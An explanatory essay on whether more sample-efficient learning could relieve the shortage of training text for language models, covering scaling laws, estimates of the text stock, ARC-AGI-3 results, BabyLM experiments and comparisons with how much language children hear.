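# Can more sample-efficient learning remove the training-data bottleneck for language models?

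## How language models use training data, and why it may run short

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to everything that might come next in a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Developers train a model by running an enormous amount of text through it and adjusting it to improve its predictions. For years, they could dependably get a better model by using more computing power and more text together. Computing power keeps growing because companies can buy more chips, but the supply of human-written text grows only about as fast as people write it. Since the early 2020s, researchers have disputed whether the supply will run out and whether a model that learned more from each page would eliminate the shortage.

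Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. As a rule of thumb, 1,000 tokens of English are about 800 words. The model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model receives a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training program then adjusts every parameter slightly to make the correct token more probable, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The finished model keeps no copy of the text to look things up in, so any facts and grammar it can reproduce come from its parameters.

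Developers judge a model by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text that they kept out of training. They take the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, flip the sign and average. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. One full pass over a dataset is called an epoch, but few developers pass over all their data exactly once. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes a model called Chinchilla, whose training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times but only about an eighth of the computer code in the dataset.

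### The Chinchilla law

Chinchilla came out of a practical question: with a fixed amount of computing, how should a developer choose between a bigger model and more text? Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, ranging from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted a formula to the losses. Researchers call such a formula a scaling law. This one is still the usual starting point:

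L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The rest are fitted constants: E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

E is the lowest loss any predictor could reach, because text is partly unpredictable. After the words "she opened the door and saw", many continuations are possible, and no predictor could pick the right one every time. The value of E is extrapolated for one mixture of text split into tokens in one way, so it is not a measured property of language in general. A/N^α is the loss added when the model is too small to hold all the patterns in the text, and it shrinks towards zero as the model grows. B/D^β is the loss added by training on too little text, and it shrinks towards zero as the amount of text grows.

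The data term shrinks slowly, though. With β at 0.28, doubling the training text removes only about 18% of the term, and halving the term takes roughly twelve times as much text. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of computing, a larger model has to be trained on less text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that as computing grows, model size and dataset size should grow in about equal proportion, which in practice means around 20 tokens for each parameter. By that rule, a hundred times more computing calls for ten times more text.

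If a developer has more computing power but no new text, it can still enlarge the model, but the loss will level off near E + B/D^β, where D is the amount of training data. This is the training-data bottleneck, in which extra computing power improves a model little because suitable new data is unavailable. Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote the best-known forecast of the shortage, told Fortune (2024) that once you hit this bottleneck, you "can't really scale up your models efficiently anymore".

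A shortage of training data would slow progress gradually. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) includes a toy calculation with the Chinchilla law in which the dataset stays at 300 trillion tokens and only the model grows. The gains flattened out after the equivalent of about a hundredfold more computing. This dataset is 600 times larger than any used to fit the law, so the gradual flattening is more trustworthy than the hundredfold figure.

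Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) write in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that data, rather than computing power, is already the limit, especially for mathematics, code and less common languages. As evidence, they cite developers' practice of filtering heavily and then reusing the best material. This shows a shortage of good text, though text overall may still be plentiful. Reusing text also violates the Chinchilla law's assumption that every training token is new.

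### How much text there is

The most commonly quoted estimate of the supply comes from Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. They started from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages, and assumed about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and about four bytes per token. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they estimated 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

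"Will we run out of data?" estimates from filtering experiments that only 10% to 40% of web text is fit for training once duplicates are removed. It then adjusts the stock upwards because developers can train on the same text several times and still gain something, which it estimates can increase the effective stock by at most fivefold. This gives an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

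The 300 trillion figure is for effective tokens, so it already counts repeated use of the same text. On the same assumptions, there are roughly 50 to 200 trillion tokens of distinct usable text.

To project when the text would run out, the researchers estimated that web text was growing by between 0% and 10% a year, while the datasets behind notable language models had been growing 2.4-fold a year. They averaged two projections of demand. One extended this trend, and the other calculated how much text models would need given the computing power likely to be available. They projected that models would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032 (an 80% interval), with a median of 2028. Developers often train a smaller model on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards, and this brings the date forward. Because datasets grow so much faster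 than the stock, even a tenfold error in the stock's estimated size moves the date by less than three years at 2.4-fold annual growth.

This forecast dates from 2024. The same group's 2022 forecast, that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024, proved inaccurate. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages can train a model as well as curated books and papers do, and that training on the same text for a few epochs does little harm. These findings raised the estimate of usable text at least tenfold without anyone writing new text, so the "stock" depends partly on training methods.

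The forecast window has now opened, and the largest training sets that developers have disclosed are roughly a tenth of the effective stock of 300 trillion tokens. Alibaba reported 36 trillion tokens, in 119 languages, for its Qwen3 models, but no figure is available for the newer Qwen3.8, according to *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a pair of Chinese models, gives 32 trillion tokens for the smaller model and 33 trillion for the larger. The largest set that Villalobos and colleagues named in 2024 was the 15 trillion tokens of Meta's Llama 3. If that had grown 2.4-fold a year, as the forecast assumed, it would have passed 80 trillion by now, so disclosed datasets have grown more slowly than expected.

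I would not rely heavily on any such tally, because the most capable models are missing from it. Even in 2024, Villalobos and colleagues had to infer a training-data size of around 13 trillion tokens for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, because the developers had not published one. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited 41 openly released models and found that 37 met their standard for stating the size of the data, but only three met it for breaking the data down by subject.

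The totals are also becoming harder to interpret. Tramel's public tracker of training sets lists a model called Trinity Large with 17 trillion tokens, over 8 trillion of them synthetic, meaning produced by a model or program. Web and question-answering text makes up only about a quarter of the data for *K2-Horizon* (2026), and most of the rest is worked solutions, rewrites and reasoning exercises. Token counts depend on the tokenizer as well. The 12.5 trillion tokens used to train *Motif 3* (2026) would count as more than 15 trillion under any of the other tokenizers its developers compared.

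Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, still repeats the 2024 range of 2026 to 2032, according to Data Stewards. If training sets grew 2.4-fold a year from DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens, they would reach 300 trillion around the end of 2028, close to the original median. Demand for computing has not eased. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and its *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year.

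These estimates cover public text, mostly from the web. That text is spread very unevenly across languages. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports that Chinese accounts for just 1.3% of web content, and the Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028. Some public text is also still on paper. According to Toohey (2026), in *AI companies are buying up old books*, AI companies are buying printed books from before 2022, in lots of a thousand to a million, because no chatbot could have written them.

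Private text is a larger reserve. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms together hold about a quadrillion tokens (a thousand trillion), and that messaging services hold about as many. Using all of this text would postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half. They doubt that anyone could do so, because it would gravely violate users' privacy, much of the text is of poor quality, and it is split among competing companies.

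The remaining option is to pay people to write. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year and would cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. This is not a practical way to get bulk text. Data made to order by experts can still be valuable in small amounts, because it can teach models particular skills that the web covers badly.

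### Sample efficiency

The other way to address a data shortage is to train models that need less text. Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given performance on a given measure. The size of a gain can depend on both the performance level and the measure. For example, a method might halve the text needed to reach a certain loss but do much less to reduce the text needed to pass a chemistry examination. Researchers often express a gain as a data-efficiency multiple, the number of times more data a standard training method would need to match the better one. Developers use the term "token efficiency" for much the same thing. *Kimi K2* (2025), for example, applies it to the algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters.

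Sample efficiency differs from compute efficiency, which is the amount of arithmetic needed for the same performance, and from parameter efficiency, which is the size of model needed. A model can be more efficient by one measure and less efficient by another. In its developers' comparison, Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many parameters, on about the same computing budget, but used more than four times as much text. The table applies the Chinchilla law to both models and to a hypothetical model of Gopher's size, trained on just enough text to match Chinchilla's loss.

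| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations (6ND) | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.30 trillion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.40 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |
| Hypothetical | 280 billion | 0.75 trillion | 12.6 × 10^23 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 1.94 |

The hypothetical model reaches Chinchilla's loss on about half the text, so it is more sample-efficient, but it needs twice the computation and four times the parameters. A developer would build it instead of Chinchilla if short of text, but not if short of chips. A claim that a model is more "efficient" is therefore informative about data needs only if it specifies which quantity fell. The smaller model in *DeepSeek-V4* beats its predecessor on most benchmarks through what its developers call a "more parameter-efficient design",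 but they trained it on 32 trillion tokens.

The argument that sample efficiency can remove the bottleneck is based on the idea that a more intelligent model would learn the same amount from far fewer documents, much as an able student can learn from one good textbook what today's models need thousands of overlapping pages to learn. Existing text would then be enough.

The counter-argument is that once a model has learned what people know, more text adds hardly any knowledge, however efficiently the model learns from it. Greater sample efficiency would then let a model reach the limit of human knowledge with less text, but not go beyond it.

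## The argument that a more intelligent model needs fewer documents

The argument that greater intelligence would end the data shortage has four premises:

1. People become competent after taking in far less text than a language model trains on, so less text can be enough.
2. People manage this because of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems, and not because of the facts they have stored.
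3. Developers can give language models more fluid intelligence.
4. A model with more fluid intelligence would learn from today's text what would otherwise take much more text.

The argument can fail at any of these steps. For instance, a model might reason very well about the information in its prompt but still need trillions of tokens of training data.

The best-known version comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), the first chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that a language model in training effectively skims a dense mathematics textbook very quickly, while a person reads a few pages slowly, thinks about them, discusses them with friends and tries practice problems until the material makes sense. Aschenbrenner thought developers could build some of this slower process into training and get much more from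 limited text. He expected them to succeed, but he also saw "a very real chance things stall out".

He pointed out that a person who could only skim the textbook would also learn little from it. The student does better than the model largely by doing more work on each page. The example is therefore a good reason to try training methods that do the same, but only weak evidence that a more intelligent model would learn more from skimming.

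More recent versions of the argument rely on the intelligence of whoever designs the training. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes that one definition of intelligence is sample efficiency, and he estimates that people are close to a million times more sample-efficient than models. He describes the AI companies' plan as automating AI research first and then having the automated researchers solve the problem. The research organisation Forethought defends this plan in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*. It expects AI systems that are superhuman at AI research to invent a learning algorithm that needs only as many examples "as a human learns from, or fewer".

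Other writers accept that people learn from much less data but doubt that current methods will close the gap. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025) defines general intelligence as learning quickly from very little new data, and predicts that bigger training runs will not produce it. Part of its case was that no language model had ever had a correct new idea in any academic field, which is no longer true. By July 2026, as OpenAI mentions in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), its GPT-5.6 Sol model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. The proof doesn't settle how much data such a model needs, since a model can have new ideas even if it learned very inefficiently from its training data.

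Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, agreed in December 2025 that people generalise much further from much less text than language models do. In The Batch's *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, he wrote that they may do so by learning continuously from feedback, by representing sights and sounds better, and through mechanisms nobody yet understands. If he is right, fluid intelligence explains only part of this ability.

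### Fluid and crystallized intelligence

The psychologist Raymond Cattell introduced the distinction between fluid and crystallized intelligence in the 1940s. Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason about new problems without relying on stored knowledge. Psychologists measure it with puzzles such as Raven's matrices, in which people work out which shape completes a pattern. Crystallized intelligence is stored knowledge and practised skill, which they measure with tests of vocabulary and general knowledge. Cattell thought people build crystallized intelligence by using their fluid intelligence to learn.

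Reasoning about unfamiliar problems is hard to separate from knowledge in practice. A mathematician proving a new theorem, for example, needs to know many older ones to make any progress.

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, gave a definition aimed at machines in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, across some range of tasks. The core of his formula is a ratio, which he averages over the tasks:

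generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalization difficulty is how much the test differs from what the system has already encountered. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system had at the start, and experience is the relevant information it has received since. If two programs play chess equally well, the one that started with less chess knowledge and practised on fewer games is more intelligent.

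If intelligence is defined in a way like Chollet's or Patel's, the claim that a more intelligent model needs fewer documents is almost a tautology, so it gives no reason to expect that anyone can build such a model. On Cattell's definition, the claim is factual and could be false, because a model that is good at solving unfamiliar puzzles might not learn efficiently from documents. The four premises require Cattell's definition.

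### Why some people learn faster than others

If fluid intelligence lets people learn from so little, people with more of it should need less material. The best large study of students gives this only limited support. *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* (Koedinger et al., 2023) analysed 1.3 million observations of students using online practice systems in mathematics, science and language courses, from elementary school to college. When practice began, students in the lower half answered about 55% of questions correctly and those in the upper half about 75%. After that, nearly everyone improved at a similar rate, about 2.5 percentage points per practice opportunity.

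At that rate, a student in the lower half needs about eight more attempts to reach the point where a student in the upper half began. Someone who saw only how much each student practiced would think the upper-half student learned faster, when the main difference was where they started.

However, the students had usually had lectures or readings before they started practising. A student who learned more from the same reading would show up in this data as someone who started ahead. The study therefore cannot rule out large differences in how much students learn from reading, which is the ability that matters for the argument about documents.

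Laboratory studies reduce the influence of earlier knowledge by having people learn arbitrary links. In one such task, participants see a word, press a key, and learn which second word that combination produces. Williams and Pearlberg (2006) found that people who learned these links faster tended to score higher on Raven's matrices. Kaufman and colleagues (2009) tested 169 adolescents and found that skill at this kind of learning predicted general intelligence even after accounting for working memory and processing speed. So fluid intelligence correlates with faster learning, at least for material that nobody knows beforehand.

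Background knowledge helps a great deal when reading ordinary text. Recht and Leslie (1988) had schoolchildren read a description of part of a baseball game. Weak readers who knew a lot about baseball remembered more of it than strong readers who knew little. A language model has read about nearly every subject, so it already has plenty of background knowledge.

All of these studies compare people with one another, and the differences among people are tiny compared with the gap between people and models. Koedinger's finding would make sense if all people shared a very efficient way of learning and differed mainly in what they had learned so far. The evidence therefore better supports the weaker premise that people have some efficient learning mechanism besides stored facts than the premise that intelligence tests measure this mechanism.

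### What the ARC-AGI tests show about models

Chollet published a test alongside his definition, and results on its successors are the most direct evidence on whether models are gaining fluid intelligence. In the early versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, released ARC-AGI-3, an interactive version with 135 new handmade games. As Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the player sees a grid of coloured cells and a set of allowed actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal.

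The score depends on how many actions a player needs. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes it as the first formal measure of learning efficiency in the series. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public to set a human baseline. The baseline was originally the second-best player's number of actions, but on at least one level an unlucky early choice could prevent a player from achieving the best result. It is now the median number of actions among the people who completed each level. A score of 100% means completing every level with no more actions than the baseline.

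Scores rose very quickly. The table's figures for March and July come from Zeng and colleagues, those for September from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and those for December from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other set-up also preserves its internal reasoning between turns and compresses long histories.

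| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | With the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | not given |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | not given |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |

With the memory features and maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and averaged 51.7% fewer per level. It wrote each game's mechanics as compact logical rules and used them to plan. Measured only by experience needed per game, it was more sample-efficient than the typical person who finished the level.

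It was also expensive. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 and covered only some of the 135 games, which works out to more than $139 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed. Such costs can fall fast, though. According to The Batch, the cost of scoring around 90% on ARC-AGI-1 fell from about $4,500 per puzzle to about $12 in the year to December 2025.

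Much of the improvement came from better memory and working methods. OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score in July by retaining its reasoning and letting it compress its history. Zeng and colleagues reached 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 by having the models write each game's rules as a program, test it against what happened, and plan with it. Neither change altered the models' parameters, so the models were more capable than their low scores in the spring suggested.

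ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (2026) found that earlier models sometimes mistook a new game for one in their training data, or completed a level without learning how the game worked.

Results on the grid puzzles are similar. The foundation also runs a competition in which systems work offline. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in 2025 scored 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at $0.20 per puzzle. Faisal reports a winning score of 91.25% in 2026.

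ARC Prize does not regard these results as proof of general intelligence, because its games have fixed rules and definite goals. The results are still strong evidence that developers can improve whatever ability these tests measure.

Results from chess suggest the opposite. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, asked models for the best move in 1,500 positions. A third of the positions had each occurred at least a thousand times in a database of master games, a third came from ten random moves by each side, and a third had pieces scattered at random over the board. The less familiar the position, the worse the models played. Without extended reasoning, their play on the scattered positions was no better than random. They also proposed many more illegal moves there, although the rules are the same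 in every position.

The illegal moves are the most informative result, because a player who understands how a bishop moves should still move it legally when the other pieces are in unusual places. Reasoning helped, but each reasoning token brought a smaller relative gain on the unfamiliar positions.

On the other hand, Pleiss and colleagues tested most of the models at their lowest reasoning settings, and the newest model was Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. They compared the models with random play and a chess engine, but not with people, who also find scattered positions harder. The study is good evidence about a model's first guess, but weaker evidence about what a current model can work out with time and a place to keep notes.

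These results would be compatible if models' abilities are mostly crystallized, with a smaller fluid part that has grown quickly where developers can build practice tasks, such as puzzle games, which are easy to build and score. If so, models could make progress on ARC-AGI-3 while improving slowly at work where examples are scarce and success is hard to judge. A more direct test would be to remove a piece of knowledge from a model and see whether the model can work it out again from what remains.

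### Learning in context and learning in parameters

GPT-6 Astra learned games in context, meaning from material in its input, without any change to its parameters. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that learns this way. It tries a few actions, then saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files that it can consult later. Deleting the files would leave the model knowing no more about the game than when it started. The system scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 without training any parameters on the test games.

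Ordinary pretraining updates the model's parameters by a fixed procedure, with no step for working out a page's implications or checking its claims against another page. Even if the model could reason well about the page when prompted, pretraining doesn't use that ability.

The weakest step in the argument is the one from greater fluid intelligence to needing fewer documents in pretraining. Success at learning in context supports the premise that models can have more fluid intelligence, but they would need fewer documents only if the training method used the model's reasoning to decide what to store. Patel doubts that pretraining has become much more sample-efficient in recent years, because openly released models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. He thinks rivals could not catch up so fast if secret training techniques drove progress, since they can copy data through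 a public interface but not techniques. This evidence is suggestive, but rivals can also discover the same techniques or hire people who know them.

In-context learning can still save training data in another way. If a model can learn a subject from a manual in its input, its developer doesn't need thousands of documents about that subject in the training set. The amount of text the input can hold limits this saving. Aschenbrenner noted that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in over a million tokens, which is only about one part in 33 million of DeepSeek's training text. The developer or user also has to supply the manual again each time.

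A well-known test of this idea uses Kalamang, a language of Indonesian New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Tanzer and colleagues (2023) gave models a grammar of the language, a word list and a small set of translated sentences. They scored the translations from 0 to 100 by how closely their character sequences matched a reference translation. The best model scored 44.7 when translating into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, while a person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. Google later reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the whole book in its input, translated about as well as a person who had learned from the same book.

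In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model learns from such a book as an able student would. They separated the book's explanations of grammar from its translated example sentences and found that almost all the benefit came from the examples. They got comparable results by training a conventional translation model on only the example sentences.

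The models still learned to translate from very little material, so the test remains an example of sample efficiency. It is much weaker evidence of fluid intelligence, because the models made little use of the rules a linguist had written out for them. The re-analysis covers models from 2024, and it would be worth repeating with models that can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game and state them explicitly.

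### Whether the efficiency comes too late

Even if models become very efficient learners, the efficiency may arrive only after the developer has used the text that it was supposed to save. A model that learns a game in fewer actions than a person has first trained on trillions of tokens, and it may owe its reasoning ability to them. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions taken in each game, but Chollet's formula would also count the relevant things that the model had learned beforehand.

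Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training makes its well-scored attempts more likely, may not avoid the problem. Patel points out that the model must already have some chance of finding a right answer before training can reinforce it. He argues that this is why AI companies pay hundreds of experts per skill to write examples.

Some evidence suggests that reasoning doesn't always require a large corpus. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes training a small model from scratch on about a thousand ARC puzzles and no other text, in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It matched or beat many language models on ARC-AGI-1 but solved only 7% of the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Faisal reports that in 2026 a model with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2. These models can only solve grid puzzles, and Vakde notes that the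 training puzzles contain every concept required to solve the test puzzles. They show that a model can learn a narrow kind of reasoning from very little data, but nobody has yet shown the same for reasoning about law or medicine.

The best reply to the objection is that training does not use text up. A developer that trains a model on 30 trillion tokens can use them all again. If that model helps to invent a better learning algorithm, as Forethought expects, the next model can be trained from scratch on the same text and learn more from it. The developer would then have to bear the expense of the less efficient training only once.

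Even without a new algorithm, earlier training can help a model learn from later datasets with fewer examples. The Batch describes an example from İnce and colleagues, who wanted a language model to handle unfamiliar kinds of data. They first trained a connecting network on large collections of images, audio and video paired with text. After that, 32 examples were enough to adapt the system to astronomical images, and its captions scored over 215 on a standard measure, against 105 for the next-best method. With a few thousand examples of molecular structures, however, a simpler method did better.

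One reply to Patel, *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real*, accepts his figures but objects that they are "measuring the wrong loop". On this view, how much data pretraining wastes matters less than how quickly the finished model can learn. This distinction matters a great deal in ordinary work. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-4 to a clever new employee who had not yet read any of the company's documents. Those documents may run to only a few million words, which is far too little to train a language model from scratch but plenty for a model that can learn from them as well as a new employee does.

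## How much less data people need than language models

The claim that people learn from far less text than models do rests on a rough estimate. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel assumes that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that is about 210 million words by age 18, close to his figure of 200 million tokens by adulthood. He compares this with the tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens in the training sets of the most capable models.

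Dividing 10 trillion by 200 million gives 50,000, and dividing 100 trillion by 200 million gives 500,000. Patel's "close to a million fold" is therefore on the high side. A million-fold gap would require a training set of 200 trillion tokens, several times larger than any a developer has disclosed. Patel also treats words and tokens as equal, but converting at 800 words per 1,000 tokens would lower these ratios by only a fifth.

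Other estimates of how many words people hear vary more than tenfold. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives an upper bound of about a million words a month for a child in talkative surroundings, and a keen reader later adds about ten million a year. For the lower bound, a child in surroundings with little talk may hear only 100,000 words a month. *Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025) puts the total for American children at under 100 million words by the start of adolescence. The table compares these figures with the 33 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek's larger model.

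| Learner | Words heard or read | Model's tokens per word |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old, lower bound (Frank) | 6 million | 5.5 million |
| Five-year-old, upper bound (Frank) | 60 million | 550,000 |
| Child entering adolescence (Wilcox and colleagues) | under 100 million | over 330,000 |
| Twenty-year-old, lower bound (Frank) | 30 million | 1.1 million |
| Adult (Patel) | 200 million | 165,000 |
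| Twenty-year-old who reads a lot (Frank) | 400 million | about 80,000 |

These ratios compare only how much each learner took in. Comparing data efficiency would mean comparing how much text each needs to perform equally well on the same measure, and a model trained on 33 trillion tokens knows far more law, chemistry and foreign vocabulary than any twenty-year-old. The ratios also rise whenever a developer adds training text. In 2023, Frank compared people with GPT-3, at 500 billion tokens, and Chinchilla, which he put at a trillion. The gap has grown about thirtyfold since then without models becoming thirty times worse at learning.

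### What models learn from a child's share of text

A fairer comparison gives a model about as much text as a child gets and tests what it has learned. Researchers have done this every year since 2023 in a competition called the BabyLM Challenge. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words in the main track, or 10 million in a smaller one. Since 2025 the rules have also limited rereading, because no child hears everything dozens of times. A model in the main track can read at most a billion words in total, counting repeats. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track for the 2026 competition, covering English, Dutch and Chinese.

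Small models do best at grammar. The BLiMP test presents pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, and a model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models trained on 100 million words did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Llama models of that size learned from trillions of tokens, so nearly all of that text was unnecessary for this kind of grammar. Wilcox and colleagues report that some of the best entries to the first BabyLM competition, in 2023, were only a few percentage points below people at judging whether sentences are grammatical.

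Knowledge of the world is much weaker. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) compares four models trained on 100 million words under the 2026 rules. The table gives the highest score among the four on each test.

| Test | What the model has to do | Chance | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Prefer the grammatical sentence | 50 | 78.2 |
| COMPS | Apply a category's properties to a new member | 50 | 57.8 |
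| EWoK | Use basic knowledge of the world | 50 | 55.4 |
| Entity tracking | Know what is where after objects move | 20 | 22.3 |
| GlobalPIQA | Judge everyday physical actions | 37.5 | 40.2 |

The best English BLiMP score that *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) gives for the main track is only a little higher, at 80.75%. Models trained on the speech that individual children heard show the same pattern. According to *Baby Scale* (2026), they improve acceptably on grammar with more data, but less on word meaning and world knowledge. A five-year-old who has heard 60 million words knows that a toy moved from the box to the shelf is no longer in the box.

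These models also fail to learn in context. The BabyLM organisers considered testing them through prompts alone, without worked examples, but concluded that the training data was too limited for the models to develop this ability reliably. They cite Olsson and colleagues (2022), who found that the parts of a network used for in-context learning form only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is about 40 to 80 times Frank's upper estimate of what a five-year-old has heard, a far smaller gap than 550,000 times. It probably understates the real gap, because continuing a pattern in a prompt is much easier than learning a new board game, and Frank notes that even children who hear little language can learn one.

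Progress has been slow. In 2025 no entry in the 100-million-word track beat the previous year's winner, which the organisers had retrained as a baseline. In the 10-million-word track, *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that ran its own research programme, from reading the literature to designing the experiments. Its model led the public ranking on 8 September 2026 with an average of 42.25 across nine measures, 0.45 points ahead of the best entry from anyone else. This is a very small step towards having automated researchers solve sample efficiency, but it shows that they can already compete with human entrants.

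A language model could learn more from 100 million words than BabyLM results show. The models in the competition are very small by current standards (the organisers' main baseline has about 120 million parameters), and the limit on how many times they can reread the text rules out some methods that a developer short of text could use.

A recent study had more success training models on sound alone. Anastasia Kuznetsova-Fantoni (2026) reports in the Russian science magazine N + 1 that Uri Hasson's group at Princeton recorded what eight children heard in their first thousand days and trained a separate model on each child's recordings. Each model received the days in order and reviewed the day's material every night, in imitation of sleep. After about a simulated year, the models could recognise the sounds of English, and they then built up vocabularies of several thousand words at almost the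 same pace as real children. Models that received only part of the recordings, or skipped the nightly review, learned far fewer words. Ordinary exposure therefore seems to be enough for learning to pick words out of speech, without built-in knowledge of language. Unlike children, however, a model trained only on sound has no way to connect most of those words to what they refer to.

### Whether evolution did the pretraining

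A common objection to Patel's comparison is that evolution has shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, so a newborn may be more like a pretrained model than an untrained one. Frank gives this as one possible explanation of the gap, and mentions the theory that infants are born with some understanding of objects, living agents and events.

Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold trained parameters. He puts its size at three gigabytes, but it holds only about 750 megabytes, because it has about three billion base pairs with four possible values each. Patel guesses that a frontier model has about five trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would take up more than 6,000 times the genome's capacity, and only part of the genome concerns the brain.

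This reply counts against the claim that people inherit something like a trained network, but evolution could still have found a good way to learn. The code that trains a language model is very short compared with the model it produces, and a genome has ample room for something similar. Patel accepts this and mentions neuroscientist Adam Marblestone's suggestion that evolution's main discovery was what the brain should minimise as it learns. If so, the case for sample efficiency is stronger, because researchers are more likely to find a compact set of learning rules than to recreate hundreds of millions of years of experience.

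People also seem to inherit rather little ready-made skill. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2024) points out in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that some prey animals walk within minutes or hours of birth, while a human baby can't crawl for its first 5,000 hours.

### Whether the senses supply the missing data

A word count leaves out what children take in by seeing, touching and moving. Patel accepts that everything a person senses before adulthood might amount to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. If the figure is between 10 and 100 billion, a model trained on 33 trillion tokens has still received 330 to 3,300 times as much data.

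If visual input is counted, a child receives more data than a language model. Koch and colleagues (2006) measured signals in the retinas of guinea pigs and estimated that a human retina sends the brain about ten million bits a second. Over the roughly 200 million seconds that a child spends awake before the age of twelve, this adds up to 2 × 10^15 bits. A training set of 40 trillion tokens contains about 1.6 × 10^14 bits, if each token carries four bits of information. The twelve-year-old has therefore received about twelve times as much data as the model.

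Gwern thinks totals of raw sensory data mean very little, because almost everything the eye sends is predictable from what it sent a moment earlier. Someone who sits in front of a screen for an hour receives billions of bits but very little new information.

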